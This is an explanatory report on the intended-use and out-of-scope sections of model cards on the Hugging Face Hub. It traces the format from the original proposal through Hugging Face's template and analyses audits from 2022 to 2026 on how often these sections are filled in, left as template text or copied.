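# Intended-use sections in published model cards: what audits find and whether downstream users follow them

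## What an intended-use section is and how Hugging Face asks for it

A model card is a document that developers publish with a machine-learning model. It describes who made the model, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it fails. The card's intended-use section states what the developers built the model for, whom they expect to use it, and which uses they consider unsuitable, or "out of scope". This section matters most when a model's makers and users never meet, as is normal on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models. Hugging Face, which runs the site, puts the number of models at over 2 million, and RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that scanned the Hub for licences in May 2026, counted about 2.9 million. A user can download one of these models, alter it and publish the result as a new model, often with little information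 beyond the card.

### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card format. People usually date the proposal to 2019 because its nine authors, most of whom worked at Google, presented the paper at a conference that January. The paper was a response to commercial face-recognition and toxic-comment systems whose systematic errors came to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. It proposed that trained models come with a document similar to the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply. Each card would run to one or two pages in nine sections, and would include test results for separate groups of people and a statement of the context in which the developers meant the model to work.

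"Model Cards for Model Reporting" puts the intended-use section second, after basic details such as the version and the licence, and gives it three prompts. Under *primary intended uses*, developers state whether they had a general or a specific task in mind, for example plant recognition worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. The answer can be as broad as they like, so "labels images" is acceptable if they built the model simply to do that. Under *primary intended users*, they state whom they built the model for, such as hobbyists or businesses. This is partly to give readers some idea of how robust the model will be to different kinds of input. Under *out-of-scope uses*, they name technologies that people might confuse with the model and related contexts in which someone might try it, and where possible they recommend a more suitable model. The idea comes from warning labels on food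 and toys. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

That sample warns users that the classifier is unsuited to short texts, but using it on them wouldn't be unethical. Later versions of the prompt put more emphasis on improper use. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which has a language model draft the card, keeps the same three prompts but adds a request for potential misuse to the last one.

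Much of the rest of the card depends on this section. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to use the intended use to choose both their performance measures and the groups of people they test on. Without a declared use, a reader can see that a model is 90% accurate and still not know whether the developers measured the right thing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

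### A short section, sentence by sentence

The paper includes a finished card for an image classifier that detects smiles. Its intended-use section consists of three bullet points.

The first one lists the applications: fun ones, such as putting cartoon smiles on real photographs; augmentative ones, such as describing details of a picture to blind people; and assisting ones, such as finding the smiling photos in a collection. A photo app developer can tell from this that the model suits the job. They can also infer what kind of mistakes the card's writers were willing to accept, because a missed smile does little harm in any of these applications.

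The next statement is "Particularly intended for younger audiences." This covers the users only loosely, since "audiences" could mean the people holding the phone or the people in the pictures. The test results in the same card help a little. They show that when the classifier reports a smile, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, so anyone whose photographs show mostly older men has reason to test it first.

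The last bullet rules out "emotion detection or determining affect" because the annotators had marked smiles by physical appearance, not by underlying emotion. This is probably the most useful of the three. A shop that hopes to measure customer satisfaction with a camera can learn from it that the output does not measure satisfaction. Because the bullet includes the reason, readers can also apply it to unlisted uses, such as judging whether a job candidate is at ease.

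A second card in the paper, for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, has a different kind of exclusion. It lists supporting human moderators as an intended use but excludes "fully automated moderation". The model, comments and scores can be the same in both cases. The only difference is whether a person looks at the result before the comment is removed, which can't be determined from the model file.

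### Hugging Face's version

On the Hub, the model card is the README.md file in a model's repository. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* describes two parts. The first is a metadata header in YAML, a plain-text format of labelled fields that software can read. The fields include language, licence and training datasets, and the Hub uses them for its search filters and for what it displays on the model's page. The second part, below the header, is free text for human readers, and statements about intended use go there. The header field closest to intended use is the type of task, such as text generation, which the Hub fills in from a configuration file for models made with the company's Transformers library. The documentation describes no field for out-of-scope uses, so a user can filter models by licence but has to open the cards one at a time to learn which developers warn against,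 say, medical use.

Hugging Face offers a template for the free text and credits it to a 2022 guidebook by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell, who was lead author on the original proposal, had by then moved to Hugging Face. In the company's *Annotated Model Card Template*, the intended-use section is headed "Uses" and has three subheadings.

| Subheading | What the author should write | Nearest prompt in the 2019 proposal |
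|---|---|---|
| Direct Use | How to use the model as it stands, without fine-tuning it or plugging it into a pipeline | Primary intended uses |
| Downstream Use [optional] | How to use it after fine-tuning for a task, or inside a larger application | Primary intended uses |
| Out-of-Scope Use | How people may foreseeably misuse the model, and what they ought not do with it | Out-of-scope uses |

The template differs from the paper in two ways. It no longer has a separate prompt for intended users, though its introduction to the section mentions them, along with people whom the model affects. The out-of-scope prompt also now covers both what the model is unsuited to and what users should not do with it. A single sentence describes misuse as using the model "in a way it will not work for" and calls for a list of what users ought not do. Developers give both kinds of answer, sometimes together.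 According to its card, *COLIPRI*, a Microsoft model for 3D medical images, is best suited to CT volumes because it was trained on them, and is for research only. A hospital could test the claim about CT volumes by experiment, but the limit to research is the developers' decision, which no experiment could confirm or refute.

All three subheadings are optional, though only "Downstream Use" is labelled that way. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a chapter of the company's course, states that cards are "not a requirement when publishing models" and that authors need not include every section. Even a missing metadata header only produces a warning on the model's page. The template's directions nonetheless call for a "project organizer" to fill in the Uses section and recommend help with out-of-scope uses from a "sociotechnic", meaning a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or rights advocate.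 They allow one person to take several roles, and someone who uploads a model alone has to take all of them.

Hugging Face's guidance is inconsistent about where to describe intended uses. The course recommends a section headed "Intended uses & limitations". Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, a guide to publishing a model, has no separate section for uses, and its instructions are to include the intended use cases in the model description. An author can therefore follow Hugging Face's advice and produce a card without a "Uses" heading, which makes such sections harder to count.

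Several tools write part of the card for the author. A button on the website imports the template and its placeholders. A script can do the same in a few lines of code. The worked example in Hugging Face's *Create and share Model Cards* builds a card from the default template, adds a description, a developer's name and a repository link, and uploads it without stating what the model is for. Some software libraries create a card when a developer uploads a model from them. One of these cards, *gemma pro 3.1b ko v0.1*, has "[More Information Needed]" under all three use headings, which is template text the author should have replaced. The checklist now also points developers to an add-on that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata.

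Another header field, `base_model`, records which existing model a new model was made from. Many models on the Hub are such derivatives, and the documentation distinguishes four kinds. A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original. A quantized version stores the same weights at lower precision to save memory, and a merge combines two or more models. If the author fills in the field, the Hub can link the derivative to its base and let users search for everything that descends from a given model. The Hub can usually work out the kind of relation by itself. However, the documentation describes nothing that would copy the base model's statement of intended use into the derivative's card, or prompt the new author to reread it.

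### Card, policy and licence

Besides model cards, developers write about use in acceptable use policies and licences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. (Open-weight means that the developer has released the trained parameters, though usually not the training code or data.) A model card gives information about what the model can do and where it falls short. An acceptable use policy sets norms by listing uses that the developer prohibits or restricts. A licence sets the legal conditions on which others may use, change and redistribute the model.

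The usage policy can be part of the licence, as it is for Meta's Llama 4, or separate from it. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models on a website, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy binds anyone unless legal terms incorporate it. Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive software licences that grant broad rights without restricting what the model is used for. Behavioural-use licences, such as the OpenRAIL family or the Llama community licence, permit reuse but forbid listed uses. Both kinds go in the same header field, and Hugging Face's *Licenses* lists the accepted identifiers.

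Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 498 had some kind of card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. For most of these models, the card may therefore be the only place where developers object to certain uses, if they do so at all.

In its template, Hugging Face tells authors to keep licence conditions out of the Uses section and link to the licence instead. In practice, cards mix the two, including the company's own. For SmolVLM, a small model that generates text from images and text, Hugging Face lists "Prohibited Uses" under the out-of-scope heading, among them scoring individuals in employment, education or credit. The repository page, *SmolVLM-Instruct*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which prohibits none of these uses, so a firm that ranked job applicants with SmolVLM would go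 against the card without breaching the licence.

### Three questions about what happens downstream

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a published model, and a company then builds a product on the result. Whether the original declaration "held" is really three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A researcher can check whether a model's intended-use statement survives in a derivative model's card by comparing the two texts. Fine-tuning can change what a model is fit for, and Chae and colleagues warn that inherited documentation may be out of date after a modification. They would let a derivative model's developer refer to the base model's safety documentation but not copy it word for word. An exact copy of the intended-use statement may therefore be worse than a new statement that differs from the original.

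Checking whether a restriction survives in a later model's licence means comparing legal terms. The card's prose hardly matters, since even a careful, complete card would not fix a problem in the licence. RedMonk notes that some models on the Hub carry an Apache licence although their developers used Llama to train them, and objects that nobody can pass on rights they do not have.

Checking whether actual use stays within what the developers declared requires looking at the product that uses the model, not just comparing documents. The Hub gives developers counts of downloads and likes, which don't show what a model is used for, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them.

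A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Someone who publishes a SmolVLM derivative could copy the full list of prohibited uses and keep the Apache licence, and an employer could still use the model for a prohibited purpose such as ranking applicants. A Llama derivative can carry the correct licence, with every forbidden use intact, while its card contains only placeholder text. Someone could also fine-tune the smile detector, publish it with an empty card and no licence, and happen to use it as its developers intended, to sort holiday photos.

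## How often intended-use and out-of-scope sections are filled in

The best site-wide counts of intended-use sections on Hugging Face date from 2022, when about half of all model cards had an intended-use heading and perhaps a fifth had any text under it. None of the main audits gives a current rate for the whole site. Most audits from 2025 and 2026 looked at popular or selected models, or counted intended use together with limitations and risks. They report figures of 60% and more, but much of the difference from 2022 probably comes from which models the researchers chose and what they counted.

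### Two counts from 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed of the large counts. On 1 October 2022 the Hub held 74,970 model repositories from 20,455 accounts, and 32,111 of the repositories had a card. That is 42.8%, which matches a caption in the paper, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. Repositories with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

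Liang and colleagues sorted the cards' sections into categories such as Training, Limitations and Uses by removing tables, code, links and images, then searching the headings and text for keywords. They included the text because headings don't always show what a section is about. For example, a section called "Model Trained Using AutoTrain" reported carbon emissions. The search put 89.51% of all sections into some category. The paper cites this figure as evidence that the method is reliable, but it is weak evidence because sections put in the wrong category still count. About a quarter of the sections filed under Uses contained practical instructions such as installation steps, so a Uses section counted as filled out does not always say what the model is for.

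| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

This table omits Uses because the paper gives its rate only in a chart. According to the text, authors filled in Training most often and the other four sections in the table least often, so the rate for Uses must lie between 17.4% and 74.3%.

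The paper's other numbers give a much closer estimate for the 100 most-downloaded models. Among their filled Uses sections, 82.1% describe what the model does, 64.3% give operating instructions and 44.6% mention misapplications. The only total up to 100 that produces all three percentages is 56 (46, 36 and 25 out of 56), so a little more than half of these models probably had a card with something under Uses. The same arithmetic gives 37 Limitations sections and 79 Training sections, each two fewer than the published rate implies, but it fits Evaluation less well.

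Liang and colleagues also used a linear regression that controls for the kind of model to estimate how fill rates were changing. The rate for Uses fell by 0.07 percentage points a week (a coefficient of −0.0007), or about 3.6 points a year. Limitations fell four times as fast, while Training rose by 0.23 points a week. With so many cards, even a slow drift is statistically significant. The kind of model mattered far more than time. The coefficients for multimodal models, which handle more than one type of data, and for models of tabular data are about 51 percentage points apart. The Hub was also doubling in size every 22 weeks. A change in the mix of uploads could easily have outweighed the weekly decline since then, so the decline is weak evidence about fill rates in 2026.

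Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, collected the cards of all 55,280 models on the Hub on 4 July 2022, three months before that snapshot. Only 21,902 models (39.62%) had non-empty cards. Two of them read a random sample of 378 of these cards and matched each section by hand to the format that Google's researchers had proposed in 2019. They found an Intended Use section in 52.4% of the sample, compared with 93.7% for Model Details, 57.7% for Training Data and 0.3% for Ethical Considerations. The sample's margin of error is about five percentage points.

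They also checked whether the sections contained anything, and reported "empty content" for Intended Use at 31%. Their chart includes cards that lack the section, so the 31% seems to be a share of all 378 cards. In that case, only about 21% of cards, roughly 80, had an intended-use section with text in it. If the 31% is instead a share of the cards with the heading, the result is 36%. Both results are well below the 52.4% of cards that had the heading. Including models without cards lowers them further, to about 8% and 14% of all models respectively. The empty-content figure is probably the most informative one from 2022, because people looked at the sections.

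### How many cards warn against a use

An author can describe a model's intended uses without mentioning any out-of-scope uses. Liang and colleagues don't report how many cards rule out a use, but their numbers give an upper bound on that count.

They found that 8.1% of filled Uses sections mention misapplications, meaning improper or out-of-scope uses. Some cards have no filled Uses section, so if no card has more than one, at most 8.1% of the 32,111 cards (about 2,600) contain such a warning there. That is at most 3.5% of all 74,970 repositories.

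The true figures must be lower, because the rate for Uses was below 74.3%, which puts them at no more than 6.0% of cards and 2.6% of repositories. If the rate was close to its lower limit of 17.4%, only 1.4% of cards and 0.6% of repositories had a warning under Uses. Warnings were much more common among the 100 most-downloaded models. Of their estimated 56 Uses sections, 25 mentioned misapplications, so about a quarter of these models had a warning there.

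Authors may also put such warnings under Limitations. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 11.6% of filled Limitations sections, for example that a model is not intended for production or is not a clinical diagnostic tool. Since 17.4% of cards had a Limitations section, these disclaimers appear in about 2.0% of all cards. If no card had both kinds of warning, the total would reach its maximum of 8.0% of cards and 3.4% of repositories. The addition is much larger for the 100 most-downloaded models, because 89.2% of their Limitations sections contained a disclaimer.

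These ceilings depend on how well the software detected warnings. It grouped sentences with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged and named the groups. The method may have missed warnings in unusual words, because a sentence that resembled few others could stay outside every group. It may also have missed very specific warnings, such as the 2019 proposal's example about texts shorter than 100 tokens, if they were placed in a group about technical limits. Still, only a very large undercount would change the conclusion that few models on the Hub in 2022 had a stated out-of-scope use.

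### Counts from 2024 to 2026

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face model cards, covering a range of model types and sizes, on eleven topics as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". Roughly 60% of the cards addressed out-of-scope use, either in detail or superficially. This is the only recent figure for out-of-scope use by itself. Intended Use was a separate topic, and the text gives no rate for it.

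The 60% figure needs some caution because Mamirov and colleagues introduce it in a passage on topics that "fell below the 50% threshold". The figure is more likely to be right than the description, since they report similar rates for safety evaluation (about 65%) and for bias and fairness (about 60%). They also describe their scoring framework as having 23 subsections, but their table lists 36.

The choice of cards is a bigger problem. More than 90% of the Atlas cards reported evaluation metrics, but Liang and colleagues found an Evaluation section in only 15.4% of all cards and 47% of the top 100. Either the Atlas cards are far better documented than the Hub as a whole, or they were scored far more generously. Either way, 60% is a poor estimate for an ordinary model.

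Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also studied popular models in *Learning From the Best*, using data from 28 February 2026. They started with 2,669,509 repositories and removed recent models, small ones and those with fewer than two likes. They compared the remaining 66,909 on 31 features, such as the length of the card and the number of code examples. None of the features records whether a card has an intended-use section, which they acknowledge as a gap.

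They did, however, look more closely at 18 cards. They drew ten from the most-downloaded tenth of their models and ten from the most-liked tenth, and two cards came up in both draws. A keyword check found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18. One of the 12 was the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which has separate passages on misuse and out-of-scope use.

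Twelve out of 18 is two-thirds, but with so few cards the true share for popular models could be anywhere from about 44% to 84%, even if the sample was random. The 18 cards were also unusually long, with a median of 1,038.5 words, compared with 451 for the most-downloaded tenth and 483 for the most-liked tenth. Longer cards have more room for a section on uses, so two-thirds is probably too high even for popular models.

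Other recent audits are much larger but measured something other than intended use. Chae and colleagues sampled the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found what they call safety-specific fields for 376 of them (75.2%). They searched the cards for words from a list of risks drawn up by the US standards agency NIST. The most common matches concerned information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183). Because a card can discuss these risks without saying what the model is for, and can carefully describe its intended users without using any of the words, the share of cards that state an intended use could be higher or lower than 75.2%.

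Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, counted sections on risks and limitations. They began with 700,072 repositories on 15 June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that looked ready for use, for instance because Hugging Face offered a way to deploy them. Hugging Face's own text scanner found a risk heading in 21.6% of these. The share fell to 2.2% when the researchers excluded sections that contained only unfilled template text. They did not count intended-use sections, but their result is relevant because they expect a proper risk section to rule out uses that the developers did not plan for. If model card authors had moved their out-of-scope warnings from Uses to the risk section, this share would have been much higher.

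*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the lowest figure, zero. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software, and for AI models it can also record licences, training data and limitations. Erfan and colleagues took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of about 2.9 million made partway through 2026. They generated a record for each model using a program from the software-security project OWASP that reads the model's repository. These records can include an `intendedUse` field, but none of the 97,940 did.

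The zero for `intendedUse` cannot be the share of cards that state an intended use. Many widely used models have cards that state one plainly, and a sample this large should have included some of them. The program did pick up other card content, including technical limitations in 16.7% of records and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8%. Most likely, it never fills in `intendedUse`, whatever the card contains. Erfan and colleagues warn that limits in the program's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. A different field, `primaryPurpose`, was present in 99.99% of records. Taken literally, one field would mean that almost every author states a model's purpose and the other that none does, so neither tells us much about what authors write. Anyone who screens models using records like these will not see the developers' declared uses, even when the cards include them.

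*Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous study under review, does not measure intended use either. It covers weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 for 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads. For 2,875 of the most-downloaded models, trained annotators recorded access conditions, languages, architecture, training methods and the availability of training data. The licence was the closest thing they recorded to a declared use. Models whose licence includes an acceptable use policy received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025.

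In the study, models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025, which is a reason not to assume that documentation has generally improved. Intended-use sections could still have become more common over the same period. The study's dataset has a column for model cards, which a researcher could use to check.

### Why the figures differ

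| Audit | Date of data | Percentage of what | How the researchers detected a section | Result closest to intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 378 random cards | Sorting by hand | Heading in 52.4%, with text in about 21% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Keywords in headings and text | Uses in 17.4% to 74.3%; about 56 of the top 100 |
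| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | Text scanner, with unfilled sections removed | Risks and limitations in 2.2% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | June 2020 to August 2025 | Downloads | Annotation by hand | None |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 selected cards | Three-level score | Out-of-scope use in about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | Risk keywords | Safety-specific fields in 75.2% |
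| Wu and colleagues | February 2026 | 18 popular cards | Keywords | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Automatic extraction | 0%, probably because of the program |

The choice of denominator can greatly change a result. Using the same snapshot and keywords throughout, Liang and colleagues found a Limitations section in 17.4% of cards. Fewer than half of the repositories had a card, so this is only 7.5% of repositories. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, the figure is 39%, about five times the share for all repositories. The share of repositories is the one needed to understand how authors behave, but a company choosing among well-known models will find the figure for popular ones more useful.

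Chakraborti and colleagues' data show the same effect. Their figure for risk sections rises from 2.2% to 7.86% among the 7,093 models (7,903 in the abstract, apparently a slip) for which they could find both model size and training data size. Developers who disclose one thing tend to disclose others, so any filter that requires complete information also selects for better cards.

Popular models have fuller cards than obscure ones, but a model's exact rank among the popular ones is a poor guide to how full its card is. Liang and colleagues found large differences between the top 100 cards and all cards. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared the more-downloaded half of their cards with the less-downloaded half and found a significant but at most moderate difference for Intended Use. Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500 models and found practically no relation between downloads and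 the number of governance-related keywords in a card. Which company had made the model mattered more in that group, with Meta and Google using many more of the keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team.

Audits also disagree because they detect these sections in different ways. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they examined, 97 of them for usage information. A program that looks only for the heading "Intended Use" will miss most of these variants. One that searches the whole text for related words will find them, but it will also match instructions for running the model. Sorting by hand avoids both errors if the readers agree with each other. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues report an agreement score of 79% between their two readers, which is good but leaves room for dispute over what belongs in the section. Sorting by hand is also slow, which is why their sample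 has 378 cards and not 32,111.

In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to judge the documentation of 50 models by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. Intended use was worth 10 points out of 100: five for the intended uses, two for the intended users and three for out-of-scope uses. Their program also searched technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, so a developer could earn all ten points for statements that appear nowhere on the card. This approach makes sense for judging a company's openness, but it doesn't show what a person sees on the model's page.

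Audits also differ in whether they count a section that has a heading but no text. When Chakraborti and colleagues removed unfilled sections, their rate for risks fell by nine-tenths. On the likelier reading of Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' figures, excluding empty sections cuts the rate for Intended Use by more than half. An audit that counts headings can therefore report a much higher percentage than one that requires text, even for the same cards.

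Counting several topics as one also raises the result. Wu and colleagues' 12 out of 18 would include a card that discusses limitations at length but omits what the model is for. In Liang and colleagues' top 100, about 56 cards had a Uses section and 39 had a Limitations section, so between 56 and 95 had at least one of them, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The two-thirds that Wu and colleagues found in 2026 is within that range, so popular cards may be no better in this respect than they were in 2022.

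## Sections that contain only template text or copied text

Many model cards have a heading about uses or risks with nothing written by the author under it. In the largest count, from July 2024, about 14% of Hugging Face's model cards had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or out-of-scope use, but only about 2% had one with any substance. Nearly all the rest were untouched template text. At least 72% of the sections with substance repeated another card's text word for word.

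### How a heading appears without any text

Some empty headings come from the Trainer, a tool in Hugging Face's Transformers library for training and fine-tuning models. In June 2021, the Trainer began publishing models with "an automatically authored model card", according to Hugging Face's *release notes* (2021).

In a version of the library before version 5, Hugging Face's code starts this card with a metadata header, followed by a sentence that names the base model and the training data, or "an unknown dataset" if the code has no name for the data. Any evaluation results come next. The code then writes three headings, "Model description", "Intended uses & limitations" and "Training and evaluation data", and puts "More information needed" under each. It ends with the training settings and software versions, which it can fill in automatically.

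The line under "Intended uses & limitations" is the same for every model. The code has fields for the language, licence, datasets and results, but none for the intended use, so a developer can add one only by editing the finished card. A comment at the top of the file tells developers that they "should probably proofread and complete it", but it is hidden on the model's web page, so developers who never open the file won't see it. By contrast, if the developer doesn't give a licence, the code copies the base model's licence into the new card.

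Hugging Face's current documentation, *Sharing*, still says that uploading from the Trainer automatically adds the training settings and results to the card. The documentation does not mention intended use.

The other source is the card template with the three use headings, which Hugging Face updated when it launched its 2022 guidebook. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*, the function that builds a card from this template accepts text for the blanks but does not require any. In the template for LeRobot, a robotics library, for example, an instruction in the licence field prints the licence if there is one and "[More Information Needed]" if there isn't.

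Cards that Transformers adds at upload follow the same template. One on Hugging Face still has the title "Model Card for Model ID" and contains the placeholder 39 times. Its only apparent content is a stock sentence under "Recommendations", that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". A keyword search for risks or limitations would match that sentence. According to the Hugging Face guide to the template, that heading is for practical advice, such as "downsample your image".

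An untouched template can be longer than a typical card, so these cards can't be identified by length either. The card above has roughly 2,800 characters, none of them written by its author. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a median of 2,073 characters across 1,247,149 cards.

### From 461,181 cards to 2,672 texts

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) measured how many sections were blank or copied. They wanted to collect the risks that developers describe, so they had to separate the sections developers had written themselves from the rest.

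In July 2024, Rao and colleagues downloaded the records of 765,973 repositories, of which 461,181 (60.2%) had a card. They searched the cards for sections that mention risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, and found 64,116 cards with at least one. Of these, 54,448 had no substantive information about risks. The default template accounts for 52,983 of them, and the other 1,465 include cards that only refer the reader to a related model's card. That left 9,668 cards. When several cards had identical text, they kept only the most-downloaded one, which reduced the set to 2,672.

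| Step | Cards | Share of all cards | Share of cards with a section |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% | |
| Section on risks or a related topic | 64,116 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Section without substance | 54,448 | 11.8% | 84.9% |
| Default template only | 52,983 | 11.5% | 82.6% |
| Section with substance | 9,668 | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| Distinct texts | 2,672 | 0.6% | 4.2% |

If repositories without a card are included, the share with a substantive section drops to 1.3%.

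Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a section discussed risks. It agreed with human annotators on 90% of 50 sampled cards. Errors at that rate could shift the count of 9,668 somewhat, but they should hardly affect the template count, because identical text is easy to recognise.

The count of written sections fits well with Chakraborti and colleagues' data from a month earlier, which give a rate equal to about 10,000 models. The counts of blank sections differ more. Chakraborti and colleagues excluded almost 89,000 models with unfilled sections, but Rao and colleagues found only 54,448 cards without substance, even though they searched every card on the Hub. Either Rao and colleagues missed many blank sections, or the other team's scanner counted headings that Rao and colleagues would not have. The 2.1% figure for written sections therefore looks solid, but the 11.8% figure for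 blank ones may be too low.

### What the 96% figure consists of

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a tool that drafts risk reports, uses the same data to claim that 96% of the cards that mention risks copy their content "from a small set of cards". Developers mostly did not borrow one another's warnings, although the figure suggests that thousands did.

The 64,116 cards contain only 2,672 distinct texts, so 61,444 of them (96%) are duplicates. About 86% of these duplicates are the blank template, so their uploaders left the section as the software produced it rather than copying someone else's warning.

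If all 2,672 distinct texts belong to the 9,668 cards with substance, the other 6,996 of those cards (72%) are exact copies, and each text appears on an average of 3.6 cards. The catalogue describes all 2,672 as having "unique risk content", which supports this reading. However, some of the distinct texts might only refer to other cards, which would leave fewer original warnings among the 9,668. In the extreme case, where each of the 1,465 remaining cards without substance had a different text, 88% of the 9,668 would be copies.

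Even the upper estimate covers only exact copies. If a developer pastes in another card's section and changes the model's name, the result counts as a distinct text, and Rao and colleagues report that numerous sections were slightly modified replicas of others. The data also don't show who copied from whom. A warning that appears on 500 cards adds 499 duplicates, whether one company published all 500 cards or 499 other developers each copied the warning once.

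### The comparison with 2022

Rao and colleagues ran the same search on the October 2022 snapshot that Liang and colleagues released, and concluded that risk reporting may have worsened. The numbers support this conclusion, though not quite in the way the paper presents them.

The paper gives two totals for the 2022 cards with a risk-related section. Its methods section and a table give 5,546, or 17.3% of all cards. Its results section gives 4,546, or 14.2%, which is the sum of 367 cards without risk information and 4,179 with it. The totals differ by exactly 1,000, so one is probably a typo, but the paper doesn't show which. By 2024 the share of cards with such a section was 13.9%, which is a clear drop if the larger 2022 total is right but almost no change if the smaller one is.

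The share of cards with a section of substance fell much more, and that fall doesn't depend on the error. It went from 13.0% in 2022, or up to 16.1% if the missing 1,000 cards all belong in that group, to 2.1% in 2024. Rao and colleagues report a decline in "completed" sections to 14%, but that 14% includes the blank templates. The number of sections with substance roughly doubled over the period, while the number of cards grew fourteenfold.

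Automatically generated cards could explain part of the fall in the share of cards with real text. If software now adds a card to repositories that would once have had none, that share falls even when authors behave as before. But the share of all repositories with a written section also fell, from at least 5.6% to 1.3%, so the extra cards cannot explain the whole decline.

The proportion of duplicates hardly changed, from 95% in 2022 to 96% in 2024 according to Rao and colleagues (their own totals give 93% or 94% for 2022). In 2022, blank sections were a small minority. The 4,179 written sections contained at most 322 distinct texts, so at least 92% were copies, and each text appeared on about 13 cards on average. By 2024, most duplicates were blank, and the share of copies among written sections had dropped to about 72%.

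A plausible reason is that the new template came out in the same year as the first snapshot, so few of the cards from October 2022 could have used it. Nobody has tested this by checking which software produced each card.

Rao and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they label speculation. They suggest that newer models are often fine-tuned from well-known base models, and that their developers may reuse the original risk section. This could explain why distinct texts fell from 1.0% of cards to 0.6%. It can't explain why fewer cards have a section at all, because a card with a copied section still has one. Reuse would also tend to raise the share of copies among written sections, but that share fell. A different guess is that developers of fine-tuned models mostly leave the template blank instead of copying from the base model, in which case these models may still explain much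 of the decline.

### Blank sections on intended use alone

None of these figures measures intended use alone. The search terms included out-of-scope uses, misuse, bias, safety and several other topics, but not intended use. As with Chae and colleagues' risk keywords, a card could match without stating an intended use, and the search could miss cards that do state one. The share of cards with a written intended-use section could therefore be well above 2.1%.

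The share of cards with a blank intended-use section is probably also higher than 11.5%. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues counted these sections separately by hand and found blank ones on 31% of cards in July 2022, or about 16% on the less likely reading. Rao and colleagues' totals for that October allow for blank sections on only 1.1% to 4.3% of cards. The Trainer had been generating cards for over a year by then, and if its heading already included the word "limitations", Rao and colleagues' search should have found those cards. Their search evidently missed most of the blank intended-use sections in 2022, and it may have missed many in 2024 too.

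A better count would record each heading separately, using a method like the one in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025). Four annotators read the cards of 500 models by hand and scored 39 elements of Hugging Face's template as having full, partial or no information. An element gets a partial score if the information is in another section or a linked research paper. A card that describes the intended use in its introduction but leaves the "Uses" heading blank would therefore get a partial score, whereas a search for placeholders would wrongly count the information as missing. The method would not detect copying, since a section pasted from another model's card can still get a full score.

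Practically every machine-readable record that Erfan and colleagues generated had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) had a description with more than placeholder content. As with the `intendedUse` field, this probably reflects the program more than the cards. Still, a company that checked only whether a description was present would pass almost every model.

### When copying is legitimate

Identical text is not always a fault, and some of it follows from Hugging Face's advice. Hugging Face recommends in its release checklist that each variant of an architecture have a separate repository. A developer who releases one model in five sizes therefore has five cards to write, and good reason to use the same intended-use statement in all of them.

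Quantized versions are the clearest case. They normally have the same purpose as the original, but it is unclear how much the compression reduces performance. In its checklist, Hugging Face advises authors to link a quantized version to its base model and "document performance differences". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* gives an example, a quantized version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model whose card combines text from the original card with material about the new files. Readers need the original statement to learn what the model is for, and the added material to help them judge whether this version is still good enough for it.

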